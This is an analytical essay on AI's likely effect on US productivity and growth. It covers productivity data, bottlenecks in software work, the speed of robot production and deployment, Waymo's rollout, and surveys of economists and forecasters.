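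The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the highest since 2020. But output per hour was only 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, so growth in the previous three quarters averaged an annual rate of about 1.6 percent. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle and close to the average since 1947. Carollo and colleagues think the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread.

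These figures are too imprecise to show an effect as small as most forecasters expect at this stage. AI may have added a quarter of one percent to TFP since 2024, or roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. A routine revision changed the bureau's first estimate of third-quarter productivity growth, 3.6 percent, by 13 times that amount. Weak productivity data in 2026, or a single strong quarter, would therefore be little evidence either way about the fast scenarios.

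Manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year and has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019. Growth was equally slow in the decade before, so AI is not the cause of the stagnation, but the figures show no sign that machines are already raising productivity in the physical economy.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 percentage points a year. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate but well below the extreme scenario. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives and found that measured gains lag behind perceived gains, which is a reason to discount such predictions. It also found that the gains come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. The cost-saving formula leaves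 out such gains, so forecasts built on it may be too low even where they are right about diffusion.

### Bottlenecks inside software work

AI has spread further in programming than in any other kind of work, and programming involves no physical labor. If cheaper cognitive work directly raises output anywhere, it should do so in programming.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines; agents that edit code while the developer watches; and agents that take an assignment and work alone. With all three, developers produced far more at the early stages of the work than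 at the late ones:

| Stage of the work | Output relative to working without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human effort each stage requires, such as checking changes and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between this effort and the previous stage's output. If the two have equal weight at a stage, even an unlimited supply of code raises that stage's output by only 26 percent when human effort stays the same.

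The savings that forecasters put into their formulas depend heavily on whether they count commits or releases. A developer who makes 2.8 times as many commits for the same pay cuts the cost of each by 64 percent, more than the 55 percent in the extreme scenario for 2030. The saving per release is 23 percent, slightly less than the 26 percent in the modest scenario. Both calculations ignore what the tools cost.

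Demand may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 on the Apple and Chrome stores, and more slowly on Google's. But Demirer and colleagues checked four marketplaces and found no increase on any of them in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need a public audience, and it judges quality only by ratings and downloads. It also covers only tools whose work people still have to check. Software AGI could by definition do that checking, so it could achieve more than the 30 percent. The study is still good evidence that the increase in speed on a single task overstates what today's AI adds, and that firms will gain much more once AI can do the last stages of the work as well as the first.

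### Electricity, computers and the J-curve

Earlier technologies had the same problem on a larger scale. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity in factories, and computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did not pick up for another decade (Messer 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*).

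The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described the pattern in 2021 as a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips after a major new technology arrives and climbs later. Suppose a company has 100 equally productive employees and takes 10 of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls by 10 percent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10 percent. The ten have built something valuable, but statisticians do not usually count new procedures as output. If the redesign later raises output by 15 percent, measured productivity jumps then, even though the work behind the gain was done earlier.

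The J-curve makes the present data compatible with a later boom, but a technology that never pays off would look the same in its early years. Evidence from individual firms can distinguish the two cases. Messer cites a 2025 Census Bureau paper that found the J-curve's dip and recovery among early adopters of AI in industry.

Messer expects AI to take five to eight years to show up in the data, compared with fifteen for computers, but works at an AI company and has an interest in a short wait. Adoption figures give a rough check, because Goldman Sachs found that gains show up when adoption reaches about half. If the odds that a US business uses AI keep growing by 66 percent a year, half of US businesses will be using it around the end of 2028. The gains will probably come later than that, because a business counts as a user if it has used AI once in two weeks, and installing electric motors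 in a factory was a much larger commitment.

### Would software AGI spread faster?

The history of electricity may be a poor guide to how fast software AGI will spread. Firms wouldn't have to build factories to use it. They could take it on much like a remote employee, by giving it duties and access to the programs their staff already use. Most of the slow work behind the J-curve is cognitive, such as redrawing procedures, connecting old databases, writing instructions and training staff. Software AGI could do nearly all of this work. A bank that now needs two years and a team of consultants to automate its loan applications might do it in a few weeks, with a manager approving the plan.

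Software AGI would also arrive in firms that had used weaker AI for years. A company that already sends its invoices through an AI agent could switch to a better model by changing a setting. Firms also seem to delegate more once AI is part of their systems. In data that Korinek and colleagues cite, people delegate whole tasks in about half of their use of Anthropic's chat application, but in about three quarters of use through other companies' software.

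Computing capacity is the most physical limit. Binder's figures imply about $4,250 of data centre equipment for each worker whose thinking it replaces. About 100 million Americans work in cognitive occupations, so matching them all would take some $425 billion of equipment. At the rate the largest data centre companies spent in 2025, by Messer's account, buying it would take less than a year and a half. If the true requirement were ten times Binder's uncertain estimate, it would take about 14 years.

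Shortages of parts could slow this further. Soto and colleagues point to high-speed memory, which is made mostly by two Korean companies, and Carollo and colleagues report that memory prices have already risen. But Carollo and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that pace, efficiency gains would make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power in about two years. Limited computing capacity therefore looks more likely to delay software AGI by a few years than by decades.

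Reorganisation is hard to speed up. Soto and colleagues separate the price of running a model, which is falling, from the one-time cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems, which nobody can observe directly. Software AGI would cut the part of that one-time cost that comes from analysis and programming. It would do less to overcome managers' resistance to losing their departments, or to free firms from supplier contracts with years left to run. New firms built around AI might take business from firms that refused to change, but winning customers from established firms takes years.

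Liability and trust would probably keep people in the process longest. When software approves a mortgage or reads a scan, someone has to answer for its mistakes, and a hospital or an insurer may insist that a person check each decision even after the software is more reliable than the person. The time spent checking then limits output. If a lawyer must read every contract, and reading one takes a quarter as long as writing it, the firm's lawyers can produce at most four times as many contracts, however fast the software writes. Trust can grow quickly where errors do little harm and are soon noticed, as in customer service or advertising, but a pension fund may not learn for twenty years whether its software gave good advice.

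The median US adult surveyed by Korinek and colleagues thinks that by 2030 people will use AI for 40 percent of the work it can do. The middle half of answers runs from 22 to 61 percent, almost the same range as the three scenarios.

About ten years seems a reasonable central guess for how long software AGI would take to go from arrival to nearly full use. US businesses are adopting much weaker AI at a similar pace, which would take adoption from 10 to 90 percent in a little under nine years. Five years is plausible for work that is entirely on screen and easy to check. Law, medicine and government could well take twenty, and together they are large enough to slow the overall pace.

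## How fast robots would have to be built and installed

Physical AGI would have to spread through the same slow-changing organisations as software AGI, and taking over most US manual work would also require tens of millions of machines. Someone would have to build and install each one, check that it is safe near people, and replace its joints as they wear out.

Buyers commonly spend a multiple of a robot arm's price on the grippers, fencing, programming and tests needed to install it. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, puts the value of a year's industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 for each of the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024.

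Safety rules also reduce what a robot produces. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* describes US guidelines that call for factories to put industrial robots behind guardrails, slow them down near people and cut their power during maintenance. Robots that choose their own movements are harder to approve than arms that repeat one motion, because inspectors have many more situations to check. The federation wants makers to certify humanoids to international safety standards, according to The Robot Report.

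### Three million robots

About 60 million Americans work outside the occupations that Korinek and colleagues call cognitive. A tenth of their hours equals the work of 6 million people. Replacing those hours would take 3 million robots if each robot worked at human speed and covered two workers' shifts.

That would be 500 robots per 10,000 workers. German factories have 469 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, and the world average is 152, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). So building sites, kitchens and hospitals would together need about as many robots per worker as German factories have after decades of automating car production.

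Suppose makers build 20,000 suitable robots in the first year and double their output every year. The total after n years is:

Total = 20,000 × (2^n − 1)

If output doubles every year, the total number of robots reaches 2.5 million after seven years and passes 3 million early in the eighth. If output doubles every two years, reaching 3 million takes 12 years. With yearly doubling, about half of the robots arrive in the final year, so a count taken halfway through would make the effort look like a failure.

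### How many robots makers ship now

Most working robots are arms in factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, bringing the world's stock to 5 million. China installed 354,000 and the US 38,500. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, annual installations would double in about ten years. Makers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 percent more than the year before. Nearly half of these move goods.

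Each of these machines usually does one narrow job. Humanoids are meant to do many, and their numbers are growing much faster from a tiny base, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) reports a count of 19,100 shipped worldwide, and Counterpoint Research (2026) counts just over 22,000. The research firm IDC counts nearly 25,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). All three worldwide counts show that shipments rose roughly four- or fivefold in a year.

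Counterpoint later estimated that over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, the 2026 total will be about 55,000.

Few of these robots replace a manual worker. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half went into entertainment, research and the collection of training data, while manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing and logistics 5 percent. The source of the 19,100 count gives a very different breakdown, with more than 70 percent in industrial and commercial uses. The two may differ mainly in labels, since a robot hired to dance at a shop opening could be counted under either entertainment or commercial use.

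The time needed to reach 3 million depends on which of these numbers a forecaster starts from:

| Robots built in the first year | Output doubles yearly | Output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (illustrative) | 7.2 years | 12.0 years |
| 55,000 (all humanoids shipped worldwide in 2026) | 5.8 years | 9.1 years |
| 10,000 (those for factories and warehouses) | 8.2 years | 13.9 years |
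| 3,500 (the US share, if it matches the US share of industrial robots) | 9.7 years | 17.0 years |

The 55,000 row is too optimistic for the US, because it would be right only if every humanoid in the world went to an American employer and could do useful work. The last row is too pessimistic if capable robots arrive, since high US wages would attract more than 6 percent of them. Wheeled robots and driverless vehicles would also do part of the work.

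Market forecasts are close to the yearly doubling. IDC now expects more than 750,000 humanoids to ship in 2030, up from the 510,000 it forecast in April in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Shipments would grow 92 percent a year to get from 55,000 to 750,000 in four years. Makers would then have shipped about 1.5 million humanoids by the end of 2030 and, at the same growth rate, about 3 million by the end of 2031. These totals are worldwide, and IDC is forecasting sales, regardless of what the robots can do.

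### Slow robots, unreliable robots and payback

Robots that work slowly or break down often have to be more numerous:

Robots needed = 6 million / (2 × speed × share of time in service)

A robot's speed is measured relative to a person's. A robot that folds napkins at 60 percent of human speed, about the best that commercial laundries had in 2026, does as much in two shifts as 1.2 people working one shift each. A robot that takes four times as long as a person, as the fastest ones did on most of the Robot Olympics tasks, does as much in two shifts as half a person does in one.

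Whether anyone would buy such robots depends on payback, the time it takes for savings to cover the cost. CGTN (2026) reported an IDC estimate that makers sold about 18,000 humanoids for $440 million in 2025, or about $24,000 each. That average includes both full-size machines and much cheaper small ones. Suppose installation costs twice as much as the robot, for a total of $72,000, and power, repairs and supervision cost $12,000 a year. The installation and running costs are invented. Suppose also that the workers earn $42,000 a year, the average that Yee and colleagues give for jobs robots could mostly do.

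| Robot | Robots needed | Time if output doubles yearly from 55,000 | Time if it doubles every two years | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, always in service | 3 million | 5.8 years | 9.1 years | 1 year |
| 60% of human speed | 5 million | 6.5 years | 10.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 25% of human speed | 12 million | 7.8 years | 13.0 years | 8 years |
| 25% of human speed, out of service half the time | 24 million | 8.8 years | 15.0 years | Never |

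If output doubles every year, an eightfold fall in a robot's usefulness delays the target by only three years, because three more doublings make up for it. But the least useful robot saves $10,500 a year in wages and costs $12,000 a year to run, so employers would not buy it and makers would have no reason to keep doubling output. Reliability therefore matters mostly because it affects demand. The fast growth of humanoid shipments is poor evidence that employers will buy robots, because buyers such as universities and entertainers don't need a robot to pay for itself in wages.

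Robots also wear out. If each lasts three years, the stock reaches 3 million later than in the first row, by two months with yearly doubling and by about a year with the slower doubling. After that, makers would have to build a million robots a year just to replace the old ones.

Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. At $72,000 each, 3 million installed robots would cost $216 billion, less than the largest data centre companies spent in 2025. Robot prices can also fall a long way. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that Chinese makers sell four-legged robots for over 90 percent less than Boston Dynamics does, with prices starting at about $1,600.

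### Targets and deliveries

Makers' production targets have been unreliable, and so have some outside forecasts:

| Who and when | Target or forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production | About 4,000 vehicles of all makes in October 2026 |
| Agility Robotics, 2023 | A factory able to build 10,000 humanoids a year | 150 to 500 a year |
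| Tesla, early 2025 | About 5,000 humanoids in 2025 | A few hundred at most |
| UBTECH, 2026 | 2,000 to 3,000 industrial humanoids in 2026, later raised to 5,000 | About 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026 | About 28,000 humanoids sold in China in 2026 | China shipped over 19,000 in the first half alone |

The outcome for Tesla comes from counts by the research firm Omdia, which Fortune (2026) cites along with the Morgan Stanley forecast. The American companies missed their targets by a factor of five or more, while the bank's forecast for China already looks too low. AgiBot and Unitree, the two largest Chinese makers, sell many of their robots for research or stage performances. Tesla wanted robots that could work in its own factories, and those are much harder to make.

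UBTECH's new guidance is a similar claim. To meet it, the company would have to deliver about four times as many robots in the second half as in the first. Tesla's plans are larger. In January 2026 it announced that it would stop making two car models and use the space in its Fremont, California, plant for a line intended to build a million humanoids a year. Forecasts of market value are even less useful for estimating deployment. RBC Capital Markets projects a $9 trillion humanoid market by 2050, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). At the 2025 average price, that would buy 375 million robots.

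### How fast factories can change over

If robots became good enough to replace most manual workers, demand would jump far beyond anything in today's forecasts. Denain and Rivière looked for earlier cases in which demand for a complex product rose suddenly, and compared the yearly growth in output before and after. The doubling times follow from their figures:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
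|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Yearly doubling is therefore well within what industry has done under pressure. But the Second World War was unusual because the US government could order carmakers to stop making cars, as it did in February 1942. Even then, new products took time. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing.

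Converting a car plant in peacetime can take less than a year. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles. Tesla's new factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, but a new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more, so conversion would help the US more than China.

Floor space would not seriously limit production. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the 0.1 vehicles that car factories make. If production doubled every year from 55,000, makers would build about 1.8 million robots in the sixth year and need roughly 20 million square feet to do it. US plants make about 10 million vehicles a year, so converting a fifth of that capacity would provide enough space.

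Parts are more likely to run short, especially precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Current world output of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could at least quadruple output by 2030 on current plans, and raise it 10- to 30-fold after a jump in demand, since making reducers takes less precision than making computer chips and doesn't require clean rooms. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's latest design has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and robots like that could triple the number of reducers needed.

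If the jump in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière expect makers to be building 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and consider 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. They assume human engineers run everything, and they leave out robots that help build robots, which could speed up later growth.

At the lower range of estimated production, 3 million robots would take one or two years of the entire world's robot output. The US would have to compete for these robots with China, where most humanoid makers and many of their suppliers are based.

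### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis show that deployment can lag behind a working machine. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin with nobody else inside. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Paid driverless rides in San Francisco followed in August 2023.

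Waymo served 14 cities by September 2026, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it served 15 metropolitan areas with a fleet of 4,000 to 4,500 cars (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). If each car does two drivers' shifts, 4,000 cars do the work of 8,000 people. So six years after the public could first ride without a driver, Waymo had replaced about 0.01% of US manual work.

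Waymo's fleet is small partly because each new city starts with few cars. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown that puts more than 1,200 of the cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver. Waymo has to map each area and set up depots and chargers there. It also needs staff who can help remotely when a car can't handle a situation.

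Expanding the software side is much faster. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The company already had cars in all five.

Waymo's fleet has been doubling roughly once a year, from about 1,500 vehicles in May 2025. The company now plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, funded partly by $5 billion of new debt (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). That would mean doubling every six months. The first step is a fleet of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would require doubling in under three months. Waymo announced the same total of 20,000 in 2018, so the plan deserves some scepticism, although this time the company has a working service in many cities.

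A machine available around the clock may not have paying work for much of that time. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. On Bloomberg's fleet figures, that is at most 24 rides per car each day. The cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove. This does not make a driverless car half as useful as a driven one, because human drivers also cover many miles between fares.

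Regulators can slow deployment or stop it. California requires one permit to operate cars without a human driver and another to charge for rides. In October 2023 the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Waymo has plans for ten countries outside the US and would have to meet different rules in each.

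Robots in a fenced factory area would avoid most of this, but robots doing home care or street repairs would be closer to the taxi case. Software AGI could shorten the mapping, but the taxis took six years to go from the first public service to 4,000 cars, which is a reason not to assume that firms will deploy robots by the million as soon as they work.

### What earlier robots did for productivity

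Industrial robots are the only kind with a long enough record to show an effect on productivity. In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Industries that did better for other reasons might also have bought more robots, so Graetz and Michaels predicted each industry's robot use from how much of its work in 1980 consisted of tasks that suit robots, such as welding. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

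That is over five times Acemoglu's estimate for AI, although his is for TFP. It also looks high given that the number of robots rose by only about 1.5 per 1,000 workers. Over 14 years, 0.36 points a year adds up to about 5 percent, which is equivalent to each robot adding the output of more than 30 people. A welding robot can speed up the line around it, but probably not by that much. Some of the gain more likely came from other improvements that firms made at the same time. Graetz and Michaels found signs that each additional robot added less than the one before.

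In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied 722 local labour markets in the US from 1990 to 2007. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Each robot replaced about 3.3 workers, not far from the two assumed above. Robots can also create jobs by making goods cheaper and raising demand, so the falls in wages and employment suggest the productivity gain was too small to offset the jobs lost.

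In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and increased employment by about 10 percent. Firms that did not adopt them lost jobs as business moved to their competitors. The gain for a whole industry is therefore smaller than the gain for the firms that buy robots, and a forecaster who multiplied the Spanish figure by the number of adopters would count some sales taken from competitors as new output.

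None of these studies covers robots that can move between jobs, so the cost-saving formula may be a better guide to what the first 3 million would add. If they did a tenth of physical work at half the present cost, the gain in TFP would be:

0.6 × 0.376 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.0113

The 0.376 is the share of workers outside cognitive occupations. A gain of 1.1 percent over six to nine years adds 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, hardly more than the pessimistic forecasts for software.

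Much larger gains could follow quickly. Replacing all physical hours would take 30 million robots. If output kept doubling every year from 55,000, makers would reach that total after 9.1 years, 3.3 years after the first 3 million. TFP would gain the remaining 10 percent or so over those 3.3 years, at around 3 percentage points a year. If output doubled every two years instead, going from 3 million to 30 million robots would take 6.6 years and add about 1.5 points a year.

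A ten-year growth forecast therefore depends heavily on when capable robots arrive. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be 28 million after nine years but only 7 million after seven, so a two-year delay would cut the number by three quarters. Six to twelve years seems a reasonable range for robots to take over the first tenth of US physical work, counting from when they pay for themselves in ordinary workplaces. Doing it in much less than six years would probably require something like wartime priority for robot factories.

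## What surveyed forecasters and bettors expect

Most of the forecasts so far come from people who built a model or set out to argue a case. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider range of people: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed it, so they weighted the economists' answers by experience and region. The weighting lowered one of the main results, economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s with rapid AI progress, from 4 to 3.5 percent.

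Respondents forecast average yearly US growth over two periods, from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. They first gave a forecast based on everything they believed, then one for each of three AI scenarios, and wrote down their reasons.

### Software and robots in the same scenario

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Work through a computer | Physical work | Probability, economists' average |
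|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | Loading a dishwasher in some modern homes, slower than most people | 39% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days | Driving anywhere a person can; doing the dishes in any US home as fast as most people | 47% |
| Rapid | Better than any freelance programmer; runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives | Dishes and plumbing repairs in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people; the most dexterous factory work | 14% |

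The rapid scenario therefore combines software AGI with something close to physical AGI. The latter falls a little short because the cost condition covers only computing, which must cost no more than a person's pay for the same time, so a robot with a very expensive body would still qualify. The scenarios describe only capability, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation or slow integration could delay adoption.

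Because the two kinds of AI advance together in the scenarios, the answers cannot show how much growth respondents expect from each. An economist who forecasts 3.5 percent growth could expect AI's contribution to come entirely from software, or equally from software and robots. No scenario combines excellent software with clumsy robots, although robots' record so far suggests that this combination may come first. Karger and colleagues did ask which of five abilities, including robotics, would matter most if it alone improved, and how likely a reliable household robot was by 2030, but they did not ask for a growth rate in either case.

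### The forecasts by group

The table gives the median forecast in each group. "AI experts" combines the company and policy respondents.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the rapid scenario | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| GDP growth to 2030, no scenario assumed | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| GDP growth to 2050, no scenario assumed | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
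| GDP growth to 2030, rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP growth to 2050, rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| TFP growth to 2050, rapid | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Without assuming a scenario, every group expects growth close to the recent 2.4 percent. Economists expect TFP to grow by 1.2 percent a year to 2030 and 1.5 percent in the late 2040s, compared with 1.0 percent recently. Labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Economists expect ageing and other trends to lower it to about 59 percent by 2050 even in the slow scenario. In the rapid scenario they expect it to fall to 55 percent, a difference equivalent to roughly 10 million jobs.

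AI experts' forecasts were widely spread around the median. A quarter of them forecast growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario, while three quarters of economists forecast 4.5 percent or less. Respondents who expected fast growth also tended to expect fewer people to work. Among economists who forecast at least 5 percent growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario, the median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6 percent, compared with 58 percent among the other economists.

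The growth forecasts to 2030 provide little information about physical AGI, because the forecast period ends almost a year before the date the scenarios describe. Robots that first became good enough in late 2030 would add nothing to growth in that period. Even so, average growth of 3.3 percent would be hard to reach. If growth stayed at 2.4 percent from 2025 to 2027, it would have to average 4.7 percent in 2028 and 2029 to meet the forecast.

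### What respondents wrote about robots and deployment

Economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption, and many respondents thought robots would spread especially slowly before 2030. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one economist wrote. Another cited the slow spread of electricity but expected AI to spread faster. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, adds that several economists doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

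Others thought robots could bring some of the largest gains. One economist singled out household robots that care for people, because demand for care is rising and the US depends heavily on immigrants to provide it. In the rapid scenario, this economist also expected robots to bring manufacturing back to the US, but forecast growth of only 3.5 percent for the late 2040s. The economist reasoned that firms might have finished adopting the technology by 2045, so most of its boost to growth would have passed.

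Several respondents also thought that AI's abilities in 2030 would matter little by 2050. One expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every scenario. The gap between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2050 understates how much growth respondents expect from AI, because even in the slow scenario AI has two more decades to improve after 2030.

### Is 3.5 percent compatible with machines doing most work?

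Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' median forecasts imply a US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 under the rapid scenario than with no scenario assumed. By the same method, it would be about 40 percent larger than under the slow scenario. These gains from software and robots together are small compared with what unlimited cognitive work alone could do. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it could eventually raise output by 166 percent, even if nobody changed jobs.

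The economists' other answers help explain the low figure, because they mostly describe an economy in which machines could do most work but people still do much of it. In the rapid scenario, they expect workers to receive 45 percent of business output in 2050, down from 55 percent in 2025. They expect white-collar jobs to remain about a fifth of the labour force, although the scenario's AI outperforms people at programming, bookkeeping and customer service. They expect the blue-collar share to fall from 13 to 8 percent and the share in care and service jobs to grow from 46 to 57 percent.

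That picture requires very slow deployment. If capable robots existed at the end of 2030 and makers doubled output only every two years, starting from 55,000 robots a year, they would have built enough to replace all US manual work by about 2046. Rules, customers' preference for human workers or weak investment would have to hold robots back for most of two decades. Respondents named such obstacles, and a delay that long is possible, but it is a much stronger assumption than a delay of a few years.

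The survey skips the years from 2030 to 2044, so a boom in that period would also be compatible with 3.5 percent growth afterward. If the economy grew by 15 percent a year for a decade from 2032, it would quadruple, and growth could still fall back to 3.5 percent by 2045. The 25 percent figure leaves out any such boom because Karger and colleagues drew a straight line between the two growth rates.

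Karger and colleagues also report that respondents who departed from the literal scenario mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive AI and slower progress in robotics. If many economists did this, 3.5 percent is closer to a forecast for software AGI than for software and physical AGI together. Economists expect labour productivity to grow 2 percentage points a year faster under the rapid scenario than under the slow one. The gain fits this reading because it is not much more than the 1.5 points Goldman Sachs once forecast from software alone.

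The same ambiguity affects another finding. Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. In Karger and colleagues' breakdown of economists' growth forecasts to 2030, different views on AI progress accounted for 0.3 percent of the variance, and different views on growth within a given scenario accounted for 16 percent. Most of the rest came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. But two economists would appear to disagree about economics when they actually disagreed about AI if one imagined clumsy robots in the rapid scenario and the other took the scenario literally. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small because respondents departed from the scenarios in similar ways. A shared tendency to discount robots would add little disagreement, but it would lower the whole group's forecast.

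### Other surveys

A second panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey. Its growth forecasts differed much less from the main survey's. The median forecasts for the late 2040s under the rapid scenario were 4 percent among economists, 5.5 percent among computer scientists and 6 percent among AI experts. Both surveys had closed by early March, so neither reflects AI progress during the rest of 2026.

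The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, a poll of prominent economists, covers a longer period in less detail. The economists judged whether ten years of AI use would substantially raise growth in income per person over the following two decades, and whether the effect would be much bigger than the internet's. Acemoglu answered "uncertain" to the first question. According to Karger and colleagues, most economists polled by the centre agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. The questions cover AI in general, so they do not separate software from robots either.

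The wording of a survey can affect forecasts as much as the choice of respondents. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, and they predicted 2.4 percent a year to 2030, about the same as in the recent past. Korinek and colleagues instead asked about AI's abilities and use, and the answers implied that GDP would be 8.6 percent higher by 2030 than without AI. The samples and dates differ, but people may well expect more from AI than their growth forecasts suggest. Karger and colleagues also showed respondents a graph of past growth beside each question, and acknowledge that this may have pulled answers towards the historical average.

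### A bet on 15 percent growth

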